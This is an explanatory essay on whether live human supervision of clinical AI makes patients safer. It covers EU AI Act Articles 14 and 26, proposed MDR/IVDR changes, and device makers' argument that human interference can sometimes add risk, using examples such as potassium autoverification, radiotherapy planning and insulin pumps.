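# Whether human supervision of clinical AI during operation makes patients safer

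## What it means to supervise a clinical AI before, during and after operation

Clinical AI is software that does part of the work of diagnosis or treatment, such as reading scans, calculating doses, drafting radiotherapy plans or passing laboratory results to the wards. Its errors can injure patients, so hospitals, manufacturers and regulators have to decide how much of its work a person should check, and when. They disagree about whether having a person supervise the software while it runs makes patients safer.

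A hospital laboratory might use software to release potassium results. A truly high potassium can disturb the heartbeat and kill, while a falsely high one (red cells sometimes burst in the tube and leak potassium into the sample) can lead to unnecessary treatment. The ward wants the result soon, and many others are waiting behind it. A technologist could read every result before release, or the laboratory could set release rules in advance and send only the exceptions to staff, which laboratories call autoverification. A radiotherapy department might use a planning system to outline a tumour and the organs around it on a CT scan and to draft an arrangement of beams and doses. Staff usually have time to check the draft, because treatment starts only after they approve the plan, but an error in the outline can recur at every session. The department could check each draft, test the system on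 past patients before buying it, or audit the plans it has already delivered. Most hospitals would want some combination of these checks, and the disagreement is over which combination to use.

### Three times at which people can check

Oversight before use covers validation, local testing and limits on use. The laboratory might run the software on stored samples from its own analysers and then fix the range of potassium values that it may release without human review. COCIR's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021), a position paper from the European trade association for medical imaging and healthcare IT, gives the example of an algorithm that screens for tuberculosis at airports. The manufacturer has locked the algorithm's design, but the user can still make it more sensitive, so that it finds more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The chosen setting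 then applies to every passenger screened, although the person who chose it may not review any of them individually.

Live supervision means that a person watches the system, or checks each of its outputs, while it is in use and before the output takes effect. Checking before the output takes effect matters more than how quickly the check happens. For example, a physicist who examines a radiotherapy plan the day after the software finished it is still supervising live, because no radiation has reached the patient. It is too late for live supervision if a technologist reads a potassium result after a doctor has acted on it, even ten seconds after.

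Oversight after use is the review of outputs and outcomes once they have taken effect, for single patients or for groups. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction by scale. In their "real-time" layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. In their "systemic" layer, a developer or safety officer watches performance over many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. They also describe a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. Systemic review comes too late for the patients whose data revealed the problem, but if somebody acts on the findings, it also serves as oversight before use for later patients.

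### How much control a person has while the system runs

COCIR defines controllability as the ability of an outside operator to intervene in a device or deactivate it in time, and classifies devices by how much control the user has. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the same scheme. Under direct control, the system performs a step and then waits for a person before it continues. Under supervisory control, it acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. In the third category, no control, the person cannot intervene in time.

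A drafted radiotherapy plan that waits for a signature is under direct control. Laboratory software that releases results while a technologist watches the queue is nominally under supervisory control. But if results reach the ward faster than anyone can read them, the technologist has no control over individual results, even if the software offers a way to intervene. The degree of control depends on how fast the system acts and what else the supervisor has to do, so a hospital cannot judge it from the product description alone.

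Many devices fall into more than one category. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, which combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. The algorithm adjusts background insulin by itself, often while the user sleeps, but the user has to start the doses for meals. Mealtime dosing is therefore close to direct control. Background dosing is under supervisory control during the day, but at night only if an alarm wakes the user.

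A second vocabulary, built on the word "loop", is more common in policy documents and less exact. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is a self-assessment checklist from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up. It uses human-in-the-loop to mean that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

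COCIR equates human-in-the-loop with direct control and human-on-the-loop with supervisory control. The first match is good, but the second is loose because the panel's definition of human-on-the-loop includes the design cycle, which belongs to oversight before use. Human-in-command does not fit on the scale. It is a power over the system as a whole, which a hospital's management can hold without ever seeing an output, although the panel also includes in it the ability to override a decision. Writers also use these terms inconsistently. COCIR itself refers to "a human in the loop" where it plainly means someone who supervises and can switch the device off. A statement that an AI product "has a human in the loop" therefore does not establish whether the person approves each output or only watches, and the two arrangements fail in different ways.

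Another possible confusion arises with systems that keep learning after installation. COCIR points out that controlling which version of such a model goes into clinical use is separate from controlling the device at the bedside. A nurse may be able to override a device that adjusts itself continuously even if nobody approves the adjustments.

### What live supervision needs in order to work

A supervisor needs to know what the system is doing and have enough time and a means to act. The International Committee of the Red Cross listed these conditions in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), where it drew on experience with civilian robots to ask how people could control autonomous weapons. COCIR applied them to medical devices in almost the same words.

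Awareness is the most demanding of these. A technologist who sees a high potassium result but not the analyser's warning about burst red cells lacks the information needed to judge it. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Any of these steps can fail, for instance when the cue sits in a different computer system or shows up only in the average over many patients. The ICRC adds that a supervisor must be able to foresee what the system will do next in order to know when to step in. This is easier when the system has a narrow task in a stable setting, so limits set before use help make live supervision possible.

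Time means the interval between the first sign of trouble and the harm, minus the time the person needs to understand the sign. A radiotherapy plan usually leaves hours or days, a potassium result perhaps minutes, and a surgical robot a fraction of a second. The means of acting can be a button, a field for typing a correction, or a phone call. It also includes permission, so a trainee who spots a misplaced outline but has no authority to change it is doing little more than watching.

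These conditions must all be met, because extra time does not help a reviewer who cannot see the error, and a stop button is no use if the reviewer sees the error too late. The ICRC warns that even meeting all of them does not guarantee a good result, because people who work with a reliable machine tend to trust it too much.

### Overriding an output, halting a procedure, withdrawing a system

A person overrides an AI when they reject or change its output, for example, when an oncologist redraws the software's outline of the bladder. A wrongful override replaces a correct output with a worse one, as when a technologist discards an accurate high potassium result because they think the sample was spoilt.

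A stop control is a button or procedure that lets a person halt a running system. For example, a person with diabetes can suspend automated insulin delivery and return to manual dosing. A safe state is a condition in which the halted system does not itself endanger the patient. A halted insulin pump is in a safe state only if the patient still gets insulin by some route, because going without it leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

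Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what it has not flagged. A radiologist may miss a small bleed on a head scan, for example, because the software did not flag it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, defines the term more narrowly as automatically relying, or relying too much, on a system's output. Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes a validated system less accurate. If a laboratory replaces its analysers, software tuned to the old ones may hold back the wrong samples.

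"Stopping the AI" can mean at least three different acts, each with different consequences for safety. Rejecting one output affects one patient and leaves the system running. When someone halts a procedure under way, such as a radiation beam during a session, the condition in which this leaves the patient matters a great deal. Withdrawing a system from service affects all later patients, and the department needs another way of doing the work by the next morning.

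Different people usually hold these powers. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the radiologist overrides a faulty reading of a head scan. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, which is a partial withdrawal, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report to the vendor. A stop control matters much more for an insulin pump than for software that only drafts, which has very little to halt. Once the radiotherapy plan exists, a stop button would not change it, so the useful powers are to reject the draft or stop using the software.

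### What "safer" should be measured by

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms from the system's operation. That standard rules out using the number of overrides or the rate of agreement between clinician and AI, although both are much easier to collect. Agreement rises when the clinician and the AI are both right, but it rises just as much when a tired clinician accepts everything. A low number of overrides may mean an excellent system or an inattentive supervisor, and a high number may include many wrongful overrides.

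Harm is rare and slow to appear, so most studies have to count errors instead. This is a reasonable substitute if the errors would change what happens to the patient. An outline that is two millimetres off in a harmless direction, for example, may make no difference to the patient.

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The supervisor catches and corrects a share *c* of those, and spoils a share *w* of the correct ones. Supervision then reduces the number of errors only if

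*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

With invented figures: out of 1,000 results the AI gets 20 wrong, and the supervisor corrects 12 of them. If the supervisor also spoils 1% of the 980 correct results, about 18 errors remain, a slight gain on the original 20. If the supervisor spoils 2%, about 28 remain, and the patients would have done better with the AI alone. The condition also gets harder to meet as systems improve. With only 5 errors in 1,000 and the same rate of correction, the supervisor gains 3 results and can afford to spoil no more than 2 before the gain is gone. (Errors differ in weight, of course. One missed dangerous potassium may outweigh several needless repeat tests, so supervision could leave more errors and still less harm. Delay counts on the other side, if a sick patient's result waits in a queue for review.)

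A study therefore needs to compare the supervised system with both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Suppose that in the same 1,000 cases, clinicians without the software would have made 50 errors, while the supervised system makes 28 and the AI alone makes 20. A study without the AI alone would show that the supervised system made 22 fewer errors than clinicians, but miss that supervision added eight. The clinician alone is needed too, because supervision might improve a poor system that the hospital would have done better not to buy. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when person and AI together outperform either one alone, and they rank it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above taking over when the system fails and above catching its errors.

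Researchers can often measure how well an AI drafts plans or reads scans on its own, without putting anyone at risk, by scoring its unedited outputs against a reference standard. This is harder for a device that acts continuously. Each dose from an insulin pump changes the next glucose reading, so researchers can't simply replay the record with the human supervisor removed.

The main positions in the dispute differ in what they expect from that comparison. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to watch a high-risk system in use, override it and stop it, because some risks remain after every other safeguard. Device makers, represented most clearly by COCIR, and some scholars argue that live supervision can itself add risk, so for some tasks it is safer to remove the person and review performance afterwards. The conditional view is that the answer depends on the task, and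 that live supervision is justified only where supervisors have the awareness, time and means to correct more harm than they cause.

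## The legal duty to allow supervision and stopping, and the case for it

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's legal briefing *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), medical software in this class must be a medical device, or a safety component of one, under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), and the MDR must require a notified body to assess it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products before they go on sale. A related regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory diagnostics. Diagnostic imaging tools, decision support and triage software are likely to count as high-risk, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

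The boundary is less clear for AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into draft medical notes. Some assessors have concluded that a scribe may not be a medical device if a doctor reviews and confirms each draft, although opinion now seems to be moving the other way. Under the older reading, oddly, the manufacturer is exempt from the rule requiring it to equip the doctor to check the drafts because it expects the doctor to check them.

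### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Validation alone therefore can't satisfy the paragraph. But the period of use is much longer than the time before a single output takes effect. A laboratory manager who reviews last week's potassium results is overseeing a system in use, although too late to help last week's patients. On its own, paragraph 1 would allow a good deal of oversight to happen after outputs have taken effect. The requirement for live supervision comes mainly from paragraph 4.

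Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers the intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, which surely includes a tired clinician signing drafts unread. It applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, transparency and accuracy. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and a provider can't use it to excuse a poorly tested product. The paragraph sets no standard of success, such as a share of errors that a supervisor should catch.

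Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here usually a hospital), or do both. For the potassium software, a built-in measure might hold back every result above a set value. The hospital might have to keep a technologist on duty who can phone the ward.

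AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, interprets this flexibility generously in a guide that is not legally binding. It accepts that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and says that verification and governance must be more demanding the less a person can oversee a system. In effect, this replaces live supervision with other checks. The guide's medical example fits this approach badly. In it, a smart insulin pump misreads the patient's blood because of a hardware fault, the system proposes a wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor's review. A doctor could perhaps review occasional dose proposals, but could not approve each adjustment that an automated pump makes overnight.

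Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the hospital's overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. An oncology department might need to know, for example, that the developer trained the outlining software on very few patients with metal hip implants.
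- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the laboratory software holds back a result, the technologist should be able to find out whether it suspects a spoilt sample or a sick patient.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, as when an oncologist discards the outline and draws a new one.
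- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The ability in (b) is the hardest for a provider to supply, because it depends on the clinician's state of mind, and being aware of a bias may do little to reduce it. AESIA suggests a forced-error mode, in which the system gives wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. This would at least measure the problem, but a hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

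Under (e), the overseer must have a means of stopping the system, and the stop must leave it in a safe state. A pump whose button simply cut off the insulin would meet only the first requirement. Article 14 does not define a safe state, so the manufacturer has to work one out for each device. If there is little to stop, as with software that only drafts plans, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" presumably allow a very simple stop control.

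Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd. The paragraph has no clinical application, but it helps in interpreting the others. Nobody may act on an identification from these systems until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

### What the text leaves open

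The legislators could have required human approval before any output takes effect, but they did so only in paragraph 5. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output of a medical system. A laboratory could release thousands of results by autoverification and still comply, as long as staff could monitor, override and stop the software. The article also does not require the overseer to be a doctor, limit how many systems one person may watch, or guarantee that person a set amount of time.

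Article 14 also contains no exception for cases where human interference would raise the risk or make the system perform worse. Device makers who believe this sometimes happens would have to argue from the purpose in paragraph 2, since oversight that adds risk defeats it, or from the proportionality wording in paragraphs 3 and 4. A manufacturer might say that a stop button on a surgical robot is not "appropriate" if pressing it halfway through a cut is dangerous. A regulator could reply that the article already covers this danger, because it requires the halt to be safe and allows "a similar procedure" in place of a button. The wording supports both readings, and under the second the manufacturer must design a safe way to stop the robot.

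### What hospitals have to do

Article 14 requires that overseers be given the means to supervise the system, and Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to appoint them. Under Article 26(2), as Dennstädt and colleagues explain, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, ensure that the input data are representative, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

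The competence and training required by Article 26(2) help the supervisor stay aware, and the required authority is part of the means to act. The article covers time only if "support" includes it. A laboratory could assign a well-trained technologist with full authority to a queue that moves too fast to read and still meet most of the article's wording. A hospital that took the duty seriously would have to treat staffing as part of the support it must provide.

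Hospitals seem poorly prepared for the Act's obligations. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for them. They advise hospitals to begin training well before the duties apply, since clinicians can't oversee or override a system whose limits they don't understand. They also count technical validation at each site among the requirements, so even the duties of the hospital that runs the system include oversight before use.

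### The case for the duty

Paragraph 2 contains the core of the case. Some risks remain after all the testing and documentation, and a person present when something goes wrong may be able to prevent the harm. A defender of the duty can support this with five premises, which need different kinds of evidence.

Validation cannot cover every kind of patient. A planning system that performed well on 500 past patients may never have been tested on one with a transplanted kidney in the pelvis, close to where the beams will pass. To support this premise, researchers could compare the system's accuracy on patients who resemble the validation sample with its accuracy on patients who don't. To justify supervision, they would also need to show that supervisors recognise the unusual patients, or at least the bad outputs. If an outline of the wrong organ looks plausible on screen, the premise is still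 true, but it is a stronger argument for limiting which patients the software may handle than for having a supervisor.

Equipment and practice change after validation, so a system's accuracy can drift. The relevant evidence would be accuracy before and after a dated change, such as new analysers, and a record of who noticed the difference first. A technologist who reads results one at a time may well miss a 3% shift that is obvious in the monthly averages. Drift is therefore a good reason to have somebody monitor the system throughout its working life, as (a) requires, but a weaker reason to check each output.

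The best argument for overriding single outputs is probably that clinicians often know facts the system lacks. A nurse may mention that the blood came from an arm with a potassium drip in it, or an oncologist may know that the patient can't lie still for twenty minutes, and software can't account for information that nobody entered. Testing this argument would require clinicians to record a reason for each override, and independent experts to score the overrides afterwards. The researchers should separate overrides based on outside knowledge from those in which the clinician merely read the same image differently. If only the overrides based on outside knowledge improved on the AI, the argument would hold, but it would justify a much narrower use of the override than clinicians now have.

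Some harm is irreversible. Nobody can undo a dose of radiation, so an audit next month may protect later patients but not this one. Evidence for this premise would show how long each kind of error takes to cause harm after the AI's output, and what share of errors a check within that time would catch. The premise is strong for radiotherapy plans and weak where a repeat test corrects the mistake. It can also count against supervision, because a wrongful override may be irreversible too. For example, a patient could die if a technologist mistakes a true high potassium result for a spoilt sample and discards it.

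One argument for supervision is that someone must be answerable for what a clinical AI does. The German Medical Association (2026), which represents the country's doctors, argues this most firmly in a position paper of 9 July. It says physicians are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including a machine-learning system's recommendations. They cannot delegate this task, least of all to an AI. AESIA similarly holds that people must never give a system complete control, partly because somebody has to account for what it does.

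This is partly a moral claim, so error counts can't settle it. Evidence can show whether investigators find causes sooner, or patients get compensation more easily, when a named person oversaw the system. It can also show whether that person had any power over the outcome. If not, the doctor takes the blame for outputs that nobody could have checked. Answerability doesn't strictly depend on live supervision, because the law can make the manufacturer pay. The German Medical Association wants this as well. It objects to a plan to delete the MDR's requirement that manufacturers hold enough financial cover for liability claims, citing the PIP breast implant scandal. Injured patients in France received compensation because French law required insurance, but the insurance did not cover patients in other countries.

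The premises about unusual patients, changing equipment, missing facts and irreversible harm show that a system in use will make errors that somebody on the spot might prevent. They justify a duty of supervision only if this person will prevent more harm than they cause, which COCIR and other critics dispute. Defenders can partly answer that Article 14 requires the ability to intervene but leaves its use to judgement, so the option seems to add protection at little risk. But clinicians who can override the system may also do so wrongly, so the risk depends on how they behave once they have the option.

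### The postponement, and the proposal to move medical devices

The duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices, so nobody has seen it applied in hospitals. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk obligations for AI in devices and laboratory diagnostics to 2 August 2028, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note to manufacturers from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

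During the Omnibus negotiations there was considerable pressure to take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk regime. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, an article by the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe, praised the European Parliament's negotiating position, under which device law would carry the high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe insisted that human oversight and the other safeguards would "remain intact" under that plan. Health Action International, a health advocacy group, disagreed in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). In March it urged members of the Parliament to reject two amendments that it called a structural weakening of safeguards, and argued that protection had to apply at once because clinicians were already using these systems. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept medical devices in the regime but delayed it. The law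 firm Taylor Wessing told manufacturers that they would still have to comply with both the Act and device law.

That may have been premature, since a separate bill already pointed the other way. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission (2025) had proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, mostly to make device approval quicker and cheaper. One article would move the two device regulations from Section A to Section B of the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I. AI in Section A products falls under the Act's full high-risk regime. Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) explains that Article 2(2) of the Act applies only a very limited list of requirements to Section B products, on the theory that the product law itself gives enough protection.

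If the Parliament and the Council accepted the Commission's text, the effect on oversight would be as follows.

| Duty now in the AI Act | Effect of the proposal | How the duty might return |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer designs the system so that people can oversee it in use (Article 14, paragraphs 1 to 3) | Lapses for medical devices | Commission acts under the MDR and IVDR, which must take Article 14 into account |
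| Manufacturer enables overseers to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system (Article 14, paragraph 4) | Lapses for medical devices | The same Commission acts |
| Hospital assigns oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support (Article 26, paragraph 2) | Lapses for medical devices | No route in the Commission's text; the Parliament's health committee wants oversight rules for health institutions |
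| Hospital checks input data, monitors the system, keeps logs and reports incidents (rest of Article 26) | Lapses for medical devices | No route in the Commission's text; the committee also wants documentation rules for health institutions |

The proposal would add two paragraphs to Article 5 of the MDR that could bring back the requirements of Article 14. Paragraph 7 would let the Commission amend the general safety requirements for devices by delegated acts, which are rules that the Commission adopts itself under powers granted in a law. When it does so for high-risk AI, paragraph 8 would require it to "take into account" Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 14. The Commission could therefore restore the oversight rules, but it would have no deadline and no obligation to copy them in full. It would not even have to consider the hospital's duties, because those are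 in Article 26, which is outside Section 2.

Some related obligations would remain. Manufacturers would still have to report serious incidents under device law, and Osborne Clarke expects that they may still have to document how they built human oversight into a product. Notified bodies would need proven competence in AI to assess these devices. Doctors would remain professionally responsible for the patient, which on the German Medical Association's account includes answering for the AI's recommendations. But unless the Commission acted, manufacturers would no longer have to provide doctors with a system designed for oversight.

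### Objections, and the manufacturers' reply

The German Medical Association supports the bill's general aim of lighter procedures but objects to the way it handles AI. The MDR has no concept of a deployer, so nobody would take on the hospital's duties. The association also argues that human oversight is too important to leave to delegated acts and should be in the regulation itself. It would prefer to delete the move to Section B, or else to write Article 14, the rest of Section 2 and Article 26 into the MDR. Failing that, it wants the Commission to "include" those requirements instead of taking them into account, and to expressly mention human oversight and deployers.

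It also warns of a gap if the old rules stop applying before new ones exist. The postponement makes this less pressing, because the high-risk duties on medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028. Patients would be worse off than under the present Act only if replacement rules were still missing after that date.

Six days later, on 15 July, a broader group protested more sharply in the *Open Joint Letter* (2026), published by the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME). Consumer and digital-rights organisations, hospital pharmacists and HOPE, the European hospital federation, also signed it. HOPE's signature is notable because hospitals would bear the cost of the deployer duties. The signatories call the proposal "an unacceptable rollback". They list human oversight with protection against automation bias, checks on training data, and transparency towards deployers among the safeguards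 that would no longer apply. They add that device law was never designed to regulate AI.

Their other main point is that most of the duplication the Commission wants to remove has already gone. Under the present Act, a manufacturer can prepare a single set of technical documents and one declaration of conformity for both laws, the same notified bodies can assess compliance with both, and incident reports go through the existing device system. They also accuse the Commission's side of reopening a question the Omnibus had just settled. This is a little unfair, because the Commission made its proposal months before the Omnibus agreement, although legislators could have dropped that part of the proposal afterwards.

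The manufacturers had set out their answer in May, in MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026). They deny that the move is deregulation, because device law would take over the AI requirements at the same level of protection. They say a single assessment would remove inconsistencies between the two laws and bring new products to patients sooner. Incidents would go to the authorities that already oversee all other devices, which helps when an AI tool works as part of a larger system. MedTech Europe points to aviation, where the EU's safety agency builds AI requirements into its existing airworthiness rules. The argument is about which law should contain the duty, and it doesn't depend on the claim that live supervision can harm patients.

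The two sides are closer on that question than they sound. MedTech Europe also finds the Commission's text too loose, and wants to require the Commission to adopt a delegated act within 12 months of the revision's entry into force. If the revision took effect before August 2027 and the Commission met that deadline, it would adopt the new rules before the AI Act's own duties were due to start. The two sides differ mainly on what the delegated act should contain. Under MedTech Europe's amendment, it would "reflect the relevant requirements" of Section 2 in a way that fits existing device rules, which leaves the Commission to decide what is relevant. The doctors want it to include all of Section 2, at the same level of patient safety. MedTech Europe's amendment also leaves out Article 26, so a hospital could receive a device with an override and a stop control without any EU rule on AI requiring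 it to appoint someone to use them.

The Parliament's committees disagree. A draft opinion for the internal market committee rejected the move, according to the joint letter. The public health committee, which leads on the bill, adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports, from the committee's press release, that members want to remove duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the MDR, and that they ask the Commission to propose rules for AI devices through delegated acts. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. That could restore part of what Article 26 now requires, depending on how the final text defines those rules.

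The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, responded the same day by warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, but the warning may still be right. The full Parliament expected to vote at its session of 14 to 17 December and could then open negotiations with the Council. Until the two agree on a new text, medical devices stay in the Act's high-risk regime, and the oversight duties are still due to start on 2 August 2028.

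## The case that live supervision can reduce safety, and the conditional view

The device makers' objection to live supervision applies whichever EU law requires such supervision. COCIR raised the objection in May 2021, almost three years before the European Parliament approved the AI Act.

### COCIR's argument, step by step

COCIR accepts that a person in the loop can make a device safer, because the user contributes judgement and awareness of the situation. Its objection is limited to particular cases and runs as follows:

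1. Some actions are safe only if they are very fast or very accurate, and a person controlling them in real time may be neither.
2. An operator who steps in may not know what state the device is in at that moment, so the intervention can itself cause harm.
3. Manufacturers must reduce risk as far as possible.
4. It may therefore sometimes be necessary to take the human out of the loop.

COCIR points out that a computer can respond before a signal has passed from a person's eye to the brain and on to the hands. It also claims that a device that relies mainly on human attention "cannot possibly keep up" with the volume and speed of algorithmic decisions. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second assumes that people must work at the machine's speed. A laboratory can make its software hold each result until someone has read it, which may or may not be worth the delay and staff time.

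The point about the device's state doesn't depend on speed. Suppose a nurse sees a high glucose reading and injects extra insulin by hand, without knowing that the patient's pump gave a correction dose twenty minutes earlier. The pump's dose was enough, and the two together could push the patient's glucose dangerously low. But the manufacturer could also prevent this by displaying recent doses prominently, and should surely try that before taking away the nurse's ability to act.

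The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Siemens Healthineers describes this duty in *Exemplary application of the EU AI Act to medical device use cases* (2024), a letter in which the German digital-health association SVDGV sent the economics ministry comments from four companies. Whether a manufacturer has to keep or remove human supervision therefore depends on which lowers the overall risk for the device in question, and COCIR was right to say only that removal may sometimes be required.

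### The eye-surgery robot, and slower tasks

COCIR illustrates the argument with an AI-based robot for eye surgery. It thinks the surgeon may have to be out of the loop because people have limited capacity to decide, limited awareness and uncertain senses. Suppose the tip of an instrument starts to drift towards the retina at one millimetre per second, and the surgeon needs a quarter of a second to notice and react. By then the tip has moved a quarter of a millimetre, roughly the thickness of the retina. Software that checked the position a thousand times a second could react after the tip had moved only a few thousandths of a millimetre.

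This is a convincing reason not to rely on the surgeon's reflexes to guard against drift, but a much weaker reason to give the surgeon no control during the operation. The surgeon could still set a depth limit beforehand, approve each stage, and halt the operation if the patient begins to stir. The robot may have no sensor for stirring, and the surgeon might have several seconds to act. COCIR uses the term "hybrid" for a device like this, which is under human control for some functions but not others.

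Its alternative also keeps people involved. It recommends "continuous oversight" together with periodic review afterwards, for single patients or for groups, but does not explain what the continuous part involves. If somebody watches the robot during the operation and can stop it, the surgeon has only moved from direct to supervisory control. If instead nobody can act until the operation is over, human oversight protects that patient only through what people settled in advance.

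The case for removing the person is stronger for another device, which COCIR's paper mentions for a different reason. A sleep apnoea machine raises and lowers its air pressure through the night, just enough to keep the patient's airway open. Approving each change live would mean waking the patient, which defeats the purpose. Each adjustment is also small, and the machine can reverse it within moments. People can reasonably supervise such a machine by setting its limits beforehand and reading its records later.

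In radiotherapy planning, by contrast, staff usually have hours or days, so the argument from speed doesn't apply. The argument from accuracy might, because an oncologist with plenty of time could still replace a good outline with a worse one. COCIR mentions a possible example from diagnosis, a DeepMind AI that reads scans of the back of the eye. In some cases where the system appeared to be wrong, the scientists realised that it had detected something the professionals had missed, and that their own reference standard might need changing. A supervisor with enough time to review the scan might still have overridden a correct reading in one of those cases. However, this is an anecdote from a podcast, and it doesn't show how often the professionals were right and the system wrong.

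Checking looks easy for other slow tasks. COCIR describes an algorithm that judges from a photograph how far a wound has healed, and notes that a doctor can look at the same photograph to see whether it chose the right stage. A mistake would often be obvious, so the argument about the robot is not a reason to remove this doctor.

Some manufacturers of planning software rely on live supervision. In SVDGV's letter, the company CADS describes software that outlines the bones of the skull, detects tumour regions and fractures, and is also meant to propose how to reposition broken bone and design implants. A technical specialist and the responsible medical specialist always review its output. CADS concludes that such a system never harms a patient, because people discuss every treatment before a patient receives it. That is too confident, since both specialists could miss the same error. CADS's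 reliance on supervision is almost the opposite of COCIR's position on the robot, but both may be sensible for the devices concerned.

### What MedTech Europe asked for

MedTech Europe first objected to duplicate regulation and only later raised safety. In its response to the Commission's early plans for AI legislation, MedTech Europe (2020) wanted medical technology explicitly excluded, arguing that device law already covered the risks. The response gives no laboratory or treatment example of oversight harming a patient, and it refers readers to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare* (MedTech Europe, 2019) for the organisation's approach to human oversight. MedTech Europe's (2021) summary of its response to the proposed Act concentrated on double assessments and conflicts with data protection law, and did not mention oversight.

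The safety claim was explicit by the following year. In September, MedTech Europe (2022) welcomed an opinion from the Parliament's legal affairs committee that tied oversight to each system's risk and automation. It said that AI in medical devices traditionally leaves the final say to the clinician, but that human intervention can sometimes impair how a device works and so affect the patient. MedTech Europe's *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* warned more sharply that human oversight "must not become undue human interference" and that excessive oversight could cause some devices to malfunction.

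The warning is difficult to test, because undue interference is bad by definition. To make it useful, MedTech Europe would have had to name a device, describe the intervention and explain how it would cause a malfunction. For instance, an interrupted pump might lose its calibration, or an interrupted scanner might have to repeat an exposure. The document gives no such example.

In December, MedTech Europe (2022) made a more specific request in response to the Council's version of the Act. It worried that the phrase "during the period in which the AI system is in use" could mean either the whole lifetime of a device or the minutes in which someone is using it. If it meant the minutes of use, MedTech Europe said, manufacturers might be unable to provide effective oversight. It wanted oversight to be "continuous or intermittent or retrospective", and human intervention to apply only where a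 person could stop the system safely.

The worry about providing oversight was reasonable, because manufacturers are not usually at the bedside, but it doesn't show that a clinician who is there would do harm. The request about safe stops concerns patients more directly. The safe-state wording in the final Article 14 is close to what MedTech Europe wanted.

In June 2023, groups representing health professionals and patients joined manufacturers in signing the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023). Judging by the quoted wording, this is the letter that Medtech Insight's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?* reports MedTech Europe and COCIR signed with 11 other health organisations. The signatories argued that excessive human interference could worsen a device's balance of benefit and risk, and objected to an absolute requirement such as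 a stop button. They did not ask for less human involvement in general, and they supported amendments under which overseers would understand the system's capacities and limits and have the support and authority to do the job.

By March 2024, MedTech Europe was largely satisfied with the AI Act's approach to oversight. Its *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) praised the revised approach, "with requirements based on contextual realities rather than a one-size-fits-all requirement". The trade association's many remaining complaints were about standards, assessments and clinical studies. This makes it harder to cite MedTech Europe as an opponent of Article 14's oversight duty as enacted.

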